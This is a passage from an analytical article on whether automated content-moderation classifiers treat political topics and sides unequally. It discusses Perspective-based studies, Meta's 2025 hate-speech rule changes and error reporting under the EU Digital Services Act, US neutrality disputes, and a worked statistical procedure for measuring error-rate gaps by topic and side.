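The first two rewrites attribute to users views they may not hold, in front of people who know them, which deleting the tweets would not do. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that users may find rewriting intrusive or manipulative, that it needs extra computing and checks for changed meanings, and that it doesn't suit direct threats or defamation. Showing users the new version and letting them accept it or withdraw the tweet would address consent, but the third rewrite would still be hostile.

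Rewriting also affects some topics more than others. Among the 20 largest topics, it changed discussions of racism and the police a great deal but changed those of education and voting very little. The researchers didn't record the writers' politics, so we don't know whether the rewrites soften one party's arguments more than the other's.

They used a statistical model to estimate that rewritten tweets would attract slightly more likes and retweets than the originals, but no users saw the rewritten tweets.

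### How one threshold can burden one side

Topics with more abuse lose more comments even when error rates are equal, as the example of guns and defence showed. If the parties discuss different topics, one party will therefore lose more comments than the other.

*Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* provides figures for 2022. It estimated users' politics from the accounts they followed, on a scale where Democratic politicians averaged −1.4 and Republican ones 1.6. These are the five topics with the most toxic tweets:

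| Topic | Tweets classed as toxic | Average lean of users |
|---|---|---|
| Accusations of lying | 26.7% | −0.06 |
| The political parties | 20.3% | +0.22 |
| Joe Biden | 15.8% | +0.64 |
| Ballots and election rigging | 7.6% | +0.20 |
| War in Ukraine | 4.8% | −0.09 |

Suppose that right-leaning users write 60% of their tweets about Biden and 40% about Ukraine, while left-leaning users write 20% and 80%. Suppose also that both groups are equally toxic on each topic, and that the classifier makes no mistakes. It will then remove

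0.6 × 15.8% + 0.4 × 4.8% = 11.4% of the right-leaning users' tweets, and

0.2 × 15.8% + 0.8 × 4.8% = 7.0% of the left-leaning users' tweets.

The platform removes over 60% more of the right's tweets than of the left's, although it removes no harmless tweets from either side. Whether this is unfair depends on whether a platform should treat people according to what they write or try to preserve the political balance of the debate. A higher removal threshold for tweets about Biden would narrow the gap, but the platform would then allow insults in those tweets that it removes from others.

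The side that loses more tweets could also change after an election. Biden was president in 2022, and his critics were mostly on the right. In the older and longer sample that Habibi and colleagues used, Trump was one of the topics that lost most. A filter that removes abuse of presidents will probably remove more tweets from supporters of whichever party is out of power.

### Toxicity by party in 2024

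More recent data show only a small difference in toxicity scores between the parties' posts. Singh and colleagues used Perspective to score 261,501 political posts on X from the 2024 US election campaign and 2.4 million direct replies, and used GPT-4o mini to guess each writer's party. The median score was 0.144 for Republican posts and 0.129 for Democratic ones. This gap is statistically significant because there are so many posts, but it is tiny. The reported effect size (a Cliff's delta of 0.014) means that a random Republican post would score higher than a random Democratic one about 50.7% of the time.

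The gaps were larger for replies, and they depended on whom people were replying to:

| Median score of replies | By Republicans | By Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| To Republican posts | 0.164 | 0.263 |
| To Democratic posts | 0.237 | 0.156 |

Supporters of both parties received higher toxicity scores when they replied to the other side. About 65% of Republicans' replies were to opponents, compared with 44% of Democrats'. If a threshold flagged 10% of replies to opponents and 5% of replies to allies, regardless of the author's party, it would flag 8.2% of Republicans' replies and 7.2% of Democrats'. The mechanism is the same as with topics, except that here the parties differ in whom they reply to.

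The party labels may exaggerate the hostility between the parties. GPT-4o mini's prompt described an angry tone towards Democrats as a sign of a Republican, and an angry tone towards Republicans as a sign of a Democrat. A Democrat who was rude to a Democratic politician could therefore be labelled a Republican, which would make replies between the parties look more toxic and replies within them less toxic. The medians are also far below any usual threshold for removal, so they don't show which party has more posts above 0.8.

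Other studies don't consistently find one party more toxic. *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* found almost no relationship between users' politics and their average toxicity (a correlation of 0.054), while Chang and colleagues' results suggested that liberals shared more toxic messages.

### Toxicity by topic on TikTok

In *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025) used Perspective to score the toxicity of transcripts from 51,680 political videos. They used keywords to sort the videos into 22 topics, with some videos assigned to more than one. Videos about racism, antisemitism and Nazi references, election fraud and the attempt to assassinate Trump had some of the highest scores.

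The article's introduction also says that videos about immigration drew high levels of toxicity, but its detailed results don't list immigration among the most toxic topics. In those results, toxic videos about immigration seemed to receive about 3.5% more likes, comments and shares, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

A comparison of the parties' toxicity can also depend on the week it covers. In the week after Kamala Harris launched her presidential campaign, toxicity scores fell in Democratic-leaning videos, while scores for identity attacks rose in Republican-leaning ones.

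The researchers found 111,114 political videos but could download fewer than half. They think users or TikTok had removed most of the others. As with the Naver comments, differences between topics may therefore partly reflect earlier moderation.

### Why the same classifier can't settle the question

Evidence that one party's supporters post more abuse often comes from Perspective or a similar classifier. If the classifier is biased against that party, it will make those supporters look more abusive than they are, and a platform accused of bias might then cite the difference to justify the extra flags.

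Suppose a classifier flags 12.5% of side A's comments and 15.2% of side B's. At least two explanations fit these numbers exactly:

| | Side A | Side B, biased classifier | Side B, more abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 10% | 13.6% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Flag rate | 12.5% | 15.2% | 15.2% |

More comments won't help to choose between them, because the flag rates would stay the same. What helps is a sample of each side's comments that people have labelled. If the labels are sound, they give that side's error rates, and the base rate follows:

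base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate).

With a false-positive rate of 8%, side B's estimated share of toxic tweets is (0.152 − 0.08) / 0.72, or 10%. Using side A's false-positive rate of 5% for both sides would raise that estimate to 13.6%, mistaking the classifier's bias for side B's behaviour.

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) tested Perspective on a set of comments. Perspective labeled 92% of them correctly, but its errors still distorted the statistical results. The paper's example is an analysis using those labels that found a small negative effect of likes on toxicity.

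Switching to another classifier may not help either. *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* trained its own model, but on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had also used for Perspective. The two models could easily share a bias from those labels.

Singh and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini's party labels against human judgments, but didn't check whether Perspective was equally accurate for both parties. Biswas and colleagues compared Perspective with human labels on 100 videos and found 92% agreement. They warn that any remaining bias could inflate the scores of videos about race, protest or polarising events, and so affect which topics and parties look most toxic. Their check can't rule this out, because eight disagreements are too few to compare two parties, let alone 22 topics. They also counted every video above the median score as toxic, a much lower threshold than a platform would use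 for removal.

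## Meta's 2025 rule changes and the duty to report automated errors

A platform can treat political topics differently by writing different rules for them, even if its software makes no mistakes. Meta did this in January 2025, when it loosened its rules on speech about immigration and gender. It also cut back its automated searches for less serious violations, which it blamed for many wrongful removals. Meta's later figures suggest a smaller share of its removals are mistakes. They don't show which political subjects the remaining mistakes affect, and the EU law that makes Meta report errors doesn't require that information.

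### What Meta changed on immigration and gender

On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would drop restrictions on posts about immigration and gender that were "just out of touch with mainstream discourse", according to PolitiFact's *New Meta policy lets users call LGBTQ+ people ‘mentally ill’*. Meta renamed its hate-speech policy and rewrote much of it. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* contains both the old and new wording. The table applies both versions to invented statements.

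| Statement | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Transgender people are mentally ill" | Banned | Allowed |
| "Christians are mentally ill" | Banned | Banned |
| "Women shouldn't serve in the army" | Banned | Allowed |
| "All immigrants are thieves" | Banned | Allowed |
| "All immigrants are murderers" | Banned | Banned |

The changes on gender are explicit exceptions that let users call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation and argue for keeping one sex out of certain jobs, sports and restrooms.

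The policy has two tiers, and immigrants as such are protected only by Tier 1, which covers the most severe attacks. Tier 1 used to ban calling a group thieves, but Meta limited its ban on criminal accusations to serious crimes, such as murder or sexual abuse, and moved lesser accusations to Tier 2. Immigrants therefore lost protection from the lesser accusations, while religious and ethnic groups kept it.

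In the introduction to its policy, Meta mentions insults and calls for exclusion in discussions of immigration, and says its policies are "designed to allow room for these types of speech". But the detailed rules contain no exception for immigration. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the rules allow an insult to Mexicans in an argument about the border, which would make reference labels on this topic less reliable.

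### Different rules and different errors

A classifier that follows Meta's current rule perfectly will flag comments calling Christians mentally ill and allow comments saying the same of transgender people. This gap comes from the rule, as with hate-speech rules that protect religions but not political parties, so retraining the classifier to follow the rule better wouldn't remove it.

A new rule can also cause errors when moderation software has learned from decisions made under the old one. Meta trains its software on reviewers' past decisions, and before 2025 reviewers treated "mentally ill" as a violation whatever the target. A classifier that still relied on those decisions would wrongly flag comments about transgender people that Meta now allows. These false positives would be concentrated on the topics where the rule had changed. Meta hasn't published figures that would show whether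 this happened.

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds but which rules independently on its moderation decisions, has described errors unrelated to the new exceptions. The Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* includes two cases in which Meta misapplied a rule. Meta removed a drag artist's video for a slur, although its policy allows people to use such words about themselves, and it failed to remove a dehumanising comment about people with Down syndrome. Two cases are too few to establish an error rate.

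Even a rule that treats both political sides alike can produce unequal errors. In March 2026 Meta said it would remove content about QAnon, a right-wing conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose left-wing one, when the content also contained signs of a threat. Software enforcing this rule could still mistake harmless posts for threats more often when they are about one movement than the other.

### Fewer searches and fewer mistakes

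In its January 2025 announcement, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. It said it would keep using automated systems to scan for serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, but would generally wait for a user to report a post before acting on less serious violations.

Waiting for user reports could make enforcement uneven across topics even if the rules and the classifier treated every topic alike. An insult in a public argument will probably reach someone who objects and reports it, but the same insult in a group of like-minded people may not. If people discuss guns mostly in public and immigration mostly among allies, Meta will find a larger share of the abuse about guns than of the abuse about immigration.

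By August 2025, Meta had cut moderation mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes. For example, if 10% of removals are wrong, halving the number of removals also halves the mistakes, with no improvement in accuracy. Removals did fall, by as much as 50% in some categories, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025).

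Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced a measure that avoids this problem, "enforcement precision", which is the share of removals that are correct. It was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share of Instagram removals that were wrong therefore fell from as much as 13% to about 8%, while Facebook's barely changed.

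Like Meta's other platform-wide figures, these averages can hide errors on political subjects. Hateful conduct made up only about 4% of the posts that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025. If the worldwide share is similar, a drop of 25 percentage points in precision on hateful conduct would lower the overall figure by only one point. Precision also doesn't count the violations that Meta fails to remove.

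Meta's estimates of how much prohibited content remains have a different weakness, which is that they exclude posts the new rules allow. Meta reported that the amount stayed steady for most types of violation after the changes, but hostility towards immigrants or transgender people could have risen without affecting the estimates.

The estimates also depend on how reviewers label the samples. Meta attributed increases in bullying and nudity in late 2025 largely to changes in reviewer training and procedures. In March 2026 it said it had begun using AI to help measure violations. If that AI fails to recognize the same violations as the AI that removes posts, the estimates will miss them too.

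### Objections to the new rules and Meta's reply

GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy organisation, condemned the new exceptions because they expressly allowed anti-LGBTQ speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, was more positive about the changes to enforcement. It welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes, and noted reports that some of these mistakes had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. EFF hoped Meta would apply looser restrictions uniformly, "and not just to hot-button U.S. political topics".

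These positions are compatible, because the old system could have wrongly removed harmless posts by LGBTQ people while the new rules expose them to more abuse.

In April 2025 the Oversight Board said Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and without publishing any assessment of their human rights effects. Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) called this a sharp rebuke. But the Board did not reject the looser approach altogether. A majority agreed with Meta's decision to leave up two videos that attacked transgender people's use of women's bathrooms and participation in women's sport. A majority also told Meta to remove two anti-migrant posts, one of which contained a racist slur. The new rules did not affect the outcome of any of these cases.

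The Oversight Board asked Meta to study how the new rules might harm LGBTQ people and immigrants, and report on this every six months. It also wanted to know whether less automated detection would affect some countries more than others, especially those in crisis. In the full decision on the two videos, the Board objected to the policy's use of "transgenderism" because rules need neutral wording to be legitimate.

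Meta replied in June 2025 on its case page, *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024). It said it had assessed the risks before making the changes and had considered safeguards such as user reports and its other policies. It promised only to assess whether the Board's recommendations were feasible, and it was still assessing them in its report on the second half of 2025. The policy still contained "transgenderism" in November 2026.

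### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 15(1)(e) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publicly report how they use automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Article 42(2)(c) requires the largest platforms to break those indicators down by official EU language. Neither provision requires a breakdown by topic or political side.

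In its report on Facebook for January to June 2025, Meta (2025) uses the "automation overturn rate" as its indicator. This is the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed. For ordinary posts on Facebook, it varied greatly by language:

| Language | Overturn rate |
|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| German | 18.5% |
| French | 15.7% |
| English | 10.7% |
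| Polish | 9.7% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% |

Meta also gives an overall rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram, which is lower than the rate for any single language on Facebook. The overall figure probably includes other kinds of action, such as the automated removal of more than 100 million accounts, so it is a poor guide to the rate for comments.

Meta calls the overturn rate only a rough indicator of errors, because some errors are never reversed and some reversals don't correct errors. The rate depends heavily on who complains. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts from each political side and is wrong about 100 on each. If complaints restore 60 of the wrongly removed posts on one side but only 20 on the other, the overturn rates will be 6% and 2%, although the software was equally accurate on both. Italian speakers may likewise just complain more than Slovenian speakers.

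The report also lists removals and complaints by policy. These figures cover removals by both people and software:

| Policy | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Restored, as a share of complaints | Restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.88 million | 94% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.36 million | 15% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 49% | 12% | 2.5% |
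| Violence and incitement | 0.68 million | 11% | 16% | 2.8% |
| All policies | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% | 3.3% |

Software made most of the removals overall, but only about half of those for hateful conduct and far fewer of those for bullying or incitement.

The last two columns also show that complaints are a poor guide to how often Meta removes posts wrongly. If everyone whose post Meta wrongly removed for hateful conduct had complained, and Meta had judged every complaint correctly, about 2.5% of hateful conduct removals would have been wrong. If unchallenged removals were wrong as often as challenged ones, the figure would be about 12%.

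Outside reviews give some reason to doubt Meta's own judgment of complaints. Users in the EU can take a dispute to a certified outside body, and these bodies reversed 295 of the 491 decisions they ruled on (60%). People probably pursue only their strongest cases, so this rate doesn't apply to removals in general. The rulings aren't binding, and Meta reported carrying them out in only 32% of disputes.

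None of the report's categories identifies a political side. The closest to a political topic is "Debated Social Issue", the reason Meta gave for stopping 44,545 pieces of content from earning money. Meta made all of those decisions automatically and reversed 848 of them after complaints. The category doesn't distinguish between topics such as abortion and immigration.

Meta could probably produce error rates by topic. Before launching a new automated tool, it runs the tool without letting it act and has people check the decisions it would have made. It also audits random samples of decisions. Labeling those samples by topic would give separate error rates for guns, immigration and other subjects, as long as the samples included posts that the software took no action on. Error rates by political side would be harder to produce, because Meta would have to infer users' politics, which EU privacy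 law treats as sensitive information.

The Act also requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, but the records don't include the post, so nobody can use them to check whether the decision was right. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study risks to society, including risks to elections and free expression. They could test for topic bias most directly by requesting a labelled random sample of both removed and remaining posts. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* also lists independent audits of its compliance, but an auditor can confirm that Meta reported errors by language without examining political topics.

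### The American dispute over neutrality

In the United States, the dispute is about whether the government may demand political neutrality from platforms. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, asked the public for examples of "technology platform censorship", in which platforms limit people's access because of their speech or affiliations. Macpherson, whose advocacy group Public Knowledge was preparing a response, expected the FTC to receive hundreds or thousands of anecdotes that its staff couldn't verify.

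Such complaints could reveal individual mistakes and suggest what to investigate, but they can't show bias between the parties because they leave out people who had no trouble or chose not to complain. If conservatives sent in most of the complaints, the reason could be unfair moderation, more rule-breaking or more interest in the inquiry. Researchers at Indiana University told the FTC that their two studies did not support claims of censorship. Macpherson's review reached a similar conclusion, but part of its evidence is the YouTube audit, which is too weak to rule out a modest bias.

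Texas and Florida had already passed laws in 2021 that restricted what large platforms could remove, and the Texas law banned removal based on a user's viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court returned both cases to lower courts because those courts had not considered the full range of services the laws might cover. The majority also said that choosing which posts to include in a feed is expression protected by the First Amendment, and that a state can't override those choices to achieve its preferred political balance.

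The Court left open how far this protection extends to automated decisions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether the protection would still apply if a platform used an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and relied on the tool to determine what counted as hateful. Platforms that moderate with prompted language models are now close to that situation, although a detailed prompt would leave more of the decision to people.

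Supporters of neutrality laws argue that a few companies control much of public debate, that users can't easily take their audience elsewhere, and that a hidden slant could affect elections. Opponents reply that such laws would let officials, who have a stake in the outcome, decide what counts as balanced. A ban on viewpoint discrimination could also prevent a platform from removing praise for terrorism unless it removed condemnation of terrorism too.

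A law requiring neutrality also faces a practical problem, because "neutral" has more than one meaning. The law could enforce independence by requiring equal removal rates for both parties, even if one party's supporters broke the rules more often. It could instead enforce separation by requiring equal error rates, but then someone would have to choose the reference labels.

A duty to publish error rates would avoid some of these difficulties, since platforms would still decide what to remove. The Texas statute already requires reports, and Meta publishes one under it. Platforms might still object to the cost, or argue that the government was using disclosure to put pressure on their editorial choices. Disclosure also wouldn't settle whose labels to use, but a platform could publish error rates under several sets of labels, including separate sets from Democratic and Republican raters.

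## How the studies compare, and how to run an evaluation by topic and side

The table compares six of the main studies by what each could test. The last column refers to three claims about bias: that flag rates differ by topic, that error rates differ by topic, and that error rates differ by side within a topic.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Reference labels | Claim it can test |
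|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, Korean news comments | Topic; labelling method | The comments, when comparing methods | A vote among the three methods; people for 120 comments | Flag rates by topic |
| Weerasooriya and colleagues, American news comments | Topic; classifier; raters' party | The comments, when comparing classifiers or raters | Democrats, Republicans and Independents, separately | Error rates by topic, if the labels are reliable |
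| Wang and colleagues, prefix test | Stated speaker and setting | The comment | Crowd workers, who had judged every comment harmless | Error rates by stated side, but not topic by topic |
| Fasching and Lelkes, target swaps | Group under attack | The rest of the sentence | None; the researchers wrote the sentences to be hostile, neutral or positive | None directly, since a target is neither a topic nor a side |
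| Jiang and colleagues, YouTube removals | Side of the video | 14 variables, through matching | None; the 14 variables took their place | Removal by the video's side, with all topics together |
| Habibi and colleagues, simulated deletion | Toxicity threshold | The original set of tweets | None; Perspective's scores decided | Flag rates by topic |

None of the six studies can fully test the claim about sides within a topic. The prefix test comes close, but it assigned a party to comments whose real writers may have supported another party or none. A study that added the commenters' sides to data like the American news comments could test all three claims.

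### The procedure

1. Write down the rule that the classifier is supposed to enforce.
2. Sort the comments by topic and by the writer's side, without using the classifier.
3. Draw a random sample from each combination of topic and side (a cell), including comments that the classifier didn't flag.
4. Have raters from each party label the sample under the written rule, without seeing the classifier's verdicts.
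5. Calculate the false-positive and false-negative rates in each cell, with confidence intervals.
6. Change only the political cue in some of the comments and run the classifier on both versions.
7. Repeat the calculations at several thresholds.

The written rule keeps differences in definitions from being mistaken for bias. It should specify whether attacks on parties, false claims, and untargeted swearing count. Raters should receive the same text as any language model being tested, which they did not in the Korean study.

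### Sorting comments by topic

A keyword search uses the text of the comment itself, whereas the Korean study used news sections. Weerasooriya and colleagues searched for the general words "gun" and "abortion" because the names of particular events might have skewed the selection. But a search for "gun" still misses a comment that mentions only the Second Amendment.

Topic models avoid the need to choose keywords, but the topics they produce may not be usable. Davidson and Bhattacharya tried between 10 and 60 topics for their tweets, settled on 30, and could agree on names for only 23. They also warn that tweets are too short to be ideal for the method. Two of their topics consisted mainly of swearing, which is a worse problem for an evaluation of moderation because such topics sort comments by how offensive they are, which is what the evaluation is trying to measure.

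A practical compromise is to use software to find candidate comments and have people confirm the topic of each one in the sample. Topic models can still help find mistakes. Davidson and Bhattacharya suggest checking flagged comments whose topics have little to do with abuse, since these are more likely to be false positives. This is a good way to choose comments for close reading, but it doesn't give an error rate.

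### Sorting comments by side

The best evidence of a writer's side comes from outside the comment, for example from a survey answer, a party registration or the accounts the person follows. Guessing from the comment's text can confuse the writer's side with the side the comment targets. Many comments give no sign of the writer's side, so the evaluation needs an "unclear" category.

Language models can make this sorting systematically worse. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small models label 280 tweets about abortion. People had labelled 67.5% of the tweets as against abortion, but with a neutral prompt the models labelled only 27.9% to 43.9% that way and put many of the opponents' tweets under "none". If an evaluator assigned sides this way, the cell for opponents of abortion could end up containing mostly their bluntest comments. The classifier might then flag those comments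 more often because of how the evaluator had selected them. These models have only seven billion parameters, so current models may well do better, but it's easy to check a few hundred comments by hand.

Random sorting errors have a simpler effect, which is to hide real gaps. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of the left's harmless comments and 15% of the right's, and 15% of the comments in each cell really belong to the other side. The measured rates will be

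0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 15% = 10.75% for the left, and

0.85 × 15% + 0.15 × 10% = 14.25% for the right.

The gap has shrunk from 5 points to 3.5, and the evaluator would need about twice as many comments to detect it.

### Sampling comments the classifier passed

An evaluator needs to label both flagged and unflagged comments to calculate a false-positive rate. The sample can overrepresent either group as long as the evaluator corrects for it.

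Suppose a cell has 10,000 comments, of which the classifier flagged 2,000. The evaluator labels 500 flagged comments and finds that 100 are harmless, then labels 500 unflagged ones and finds that 400 are harmless. The raw false-positive rate in this sample is 100 / 500, or 20%. But each flagged comment in the sample represents 4 comments in the cell and each unflagged one represents 16, so the correct estimate is

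(100 × 4) / (100 × 4 + 400 × 16) = 5.9%.

The same correction matters for the American news comments. By design, two thirds of the comments in the general set had four or more flags, but the paper describes no such quotas for the gun and abortion sets. Comparing raw error rates across the three sets would therefore be misleading.

Existing hate-speech datasets are a poor substitute for a fresh sample. *HateDay* (2024) labelled a representative day of tweets and found that political hate speech was much more common among them than in academic datasets for two thirds of the 12 languages or countries it studied. It also found that many of the harmless tweets with the highest scores quoted or mentioned someone else's hate speech. People who argue about politics do this often, so a test set without such comments could make a classifier look better on politics than it is.

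Error rates also vary greatly between datasets. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) tested moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on four public datasets. Amazon's false-positive rate was 7.5% on one and 46.3% on another. The researchers suspect that Amazon had trained its service on the dataset with the lower rate. That possibility is another reason to test on new comments.

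Comments by the same person or under the same article tend to be similar, so the sample should include only a few from each. Otherwise the confidence intervals will be too narrow, as they probably were in the YouTube audit.

### Labels from each party

The evaluator should calculate every error rate at least twice, once using the majority labels of Democratic raters and once using those of Republican raters (or supporters of the equivalent parties in other countries). A gap between sides that appears with both sets of labels is much harder to dismiss than one that appears with only one.

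A single combined label is also useful if each party has equal weight. Suppose 5 of 6 Democrats and 4 of 12 Republicans call a comment offensive. Pooling the votes produces a tie, at 9 of 18, and gives Republicans twice the weight of Democrats. Averaging the two parties' shares gives (83% + 33%) / 2 = 58%, so the combined label is offensive.

Individual raters are also a useful benchmark, as they were for Yue and Vance. If individual raters, judged against the majority of the others, show a 4-point gap between the sides, a 5-point gap in the software is less remarkable and may come from the labels or the rule.

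### The topic-by-side gap

The topic-by-side gap is the difference between the two sides' false-positive rates within one topic. Write S for the writer's side, with F, Y and T as before for the flag, the reference label and the topic. The gap for topic t is

G(t) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, T = t, S = right) − P(F = 1 | Y = 0, T = t, S = left).

A positive gap means the classifier wrongly flags the right more often. The same calculation for missed offensive comments uses F = 0 and Y = 1.

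Suppose the evaluator has 600 inoffensive comments in each of four cells:

| Inoffensive comments flagged | Left | Right | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party politics | 60 of 600 (10%) | 90 of 600 (15%) | 12.5% |
| Defence | 90 of 600 (15%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 12.5% |
| Both topics | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Anyone who compared only the two sides would find no difference, and neither would anyone who compared only the two topics. Yet the gap is +5 points on party politics and −5 on defence. Each has a standard error of

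√(0.10 × 0.90 / 600 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 600) = 0.019, or 1.9 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated gap, so it runs from about 1.3 to 8.7 points on party politics and from about −8.7 to −1.3 points on defence.

Next, to find out whether the gap changes between topics, the evaluator has to test the difference between the two gaps. Finding a significant gap on one topic and an insignificant one on another isn't enough, because the two gaps could still be nearly equal. Here the difference is 5 − (−5) = 10 points, with a standard error of √(1.9² + 1.9²) = 2.7 and an interval from about 4.7 to 15.3.

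With more than two topics, one test can cover them all:

Q = Σ (G(t) − Ḡ)² / SE(t)².

Here SE(t) is the standard error of the gap on topic t, and Ḡ is the average gap, weighted toward topics with smaller standard errors. If the true gap were the same on all six topics, Q would exceed 11.1 only 5% of the time. Q would be low even if the classifier treated one side worse by the same amount on every topic, so the evaluator should also report the average gap.

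### How many comments to label

The number of inoffensive comments needed in each cell to detect a difference between rates p and q is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). For rates of 10% and 15%,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680.

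People have to label comments to find out which are inoffensive. If 35% are offensive, as in the small human check of Korean comments, the evaluator has to label about 680 / 0.65, or 1,050, comments per cell to get 680 inoffensive ones. Six topics and two sides make 12 cells, for a total of about 12,600 comments to label.

Having six Democrats and six Republicans rate each comment would take about 151,000 judgments. Weerasooriya and colleagues paid raters 10 cents per comment. At that rate, the labels would cost about $15,000 before fees, which a platform and many research groups could afford.

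Other goals need more comments:

| Goal | Inoffensive comments per cell | Labels per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detect 10% against 15% on one topic | 680 | 1,050 |
| The same, with a correction for testing six topics | 1,050 | 1,620 |
| Show that a 5-point gap on one topic is absent from another | 1,250 | 1,920 |
| Detect 10% against 12.5% on one topic | 2,500 | 3,850 |

False-negative rates are harder to compare because they use only the offensive comments. A cell with 1,050 labels would have about 370. If the classifier misses 20% of one side's offensive comments, it would have to miss about 29% of the other side's for the evaluator to reliably detect a difference.

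### Small cells and repeated tests

Some topics won't have enough comments from both sides. An evaluator could combine related topics before looking at the results, or report the result with a wide confidence interval and draw no conclusion from it. Even if a classifier flags none of 50 harmless comments, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 6% or 7%.

Another option is a multilevel model, which estimates all the gaps together and pulls the noisiest ones towards the average. This makes a chance result in a small cell less likely to be reported as a major finding. But it can also hide a real gap that affects only one small topic, so evaluators should report the raw figures beside the adjusted ones.

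Testing many topics creates the opposite risk of finding a gap where none exists. With six independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Dividing the 5% level by six brings the total risk back to at most 5%, but requires the larger sample in the table above. The risk grows if the evaluator also tries several classifiers, thresholds and sets of labels and reports the most striking result. A simple protection is to choose one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

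### Adding matched pairs

The cells show whether one side loses more harmless comments, but not why. For example, the right's comments on party politics might contain more swearing. Matched pairs, like those in the prefix and target-swap tests, can separate the effect of such differences from the effect of the political cue itself.

Pairs also need fewer comments. Suppose that, out of 600 harmless comments, the classifier flags 39 only with a right-wing cue and 9 only with a left-wing cue. The difference is 30 / 600, or 5 points, and its standard error is

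√(39 + 9 − 30² / 600) / 600 = 0.011, or 1.1 points.

The interval runs from 2.8 to 7.2 points, compared with 1.3 to 8.7 for separate groups of the same size.

*Watching the Watchers* says this kind of test assumes that both versions are equally harmless and that neither cue has a special meaning in the sentence. Political comments can easily break the second assumption. "Republicans stormed the Capitol" refers to a real event, while "Democrats stormed the Capitol" is a false claim. People should check the pairs before they are run through the classifier, and each side should appear under several names, such as "Democrats", "liberals" and "the left", so that the result doesn't depend on one word.

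The audit of the four services compared minority groups with majority groups, not political sides, but its results are still useful for designing a political test. Hartmann and colleagues found larger score differences on harmless text than on toxic text. They note that scores are capped, so changing a group's name can add little to a sentence that already scores near 1. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a larger follow-up, found the same pattern. Testing only vicious comments could therefore miss a bias that matters for mild ones. In both studies, the differences also varied more in realistic text than in simple templates, so a political test should include real comments.

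If the cells show a gap between the two sides but the pairs don't, the cause is probably how the two sides write or who they write to, not the political cue itself.

### Subgroup AUC

Some researchers prefer measures that don't depend on a threshold. The most common is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen offensive comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Garg and colleagues list several versions for groups:

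- Subgroup AUC compares a group's offensive comments with the same group's harmless comments.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares offensive comments from outside the group with harmless ones from inside it. A low value suggests false positives within the group.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmless comments from outside the group with offensive ones from inside it. A low value suggests that the classifier misses the group's offensive comments.

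To look for bias between sides within a topic, the background should be the other side's comments on the same topic. Suppose a classifier gives every comment from the right 0.25 more than it would give the same comment from the left:

| | Harmless comments | Offensive comments |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.70 |
| Right | 0.45, 0.65 | 0.75, 0.95 |

Subgroup AUC is 1 for both sides, because each side's offensive comments all score above its harmless ones. The bias appears in the BPSN AUC for the right, which is 0.75. There are four ways to pair an offensive comment from the left with a harmless one from the right, and the offensive comment scores higher in three of them. At a threshold of 0.6, the classifier would wrongly flag one of the right's two harmless comments and neither of the left's.

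These measures can reveal a shift in scores before anyone has picked a threshold, but they don't show how many people the shift affects. A difference between scores of 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the AUC just as much as one between 0.7 and 0.8, even if the platform flags only comments above 0.75. These measures should therefore supplement error rates.

An AUC also needs real scores. *Watching the Watchers* reports AUCs for its four services, but in 14 of 16 cases the published figure equals

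1 − (false-positive rate + false-negative rate) / 2.

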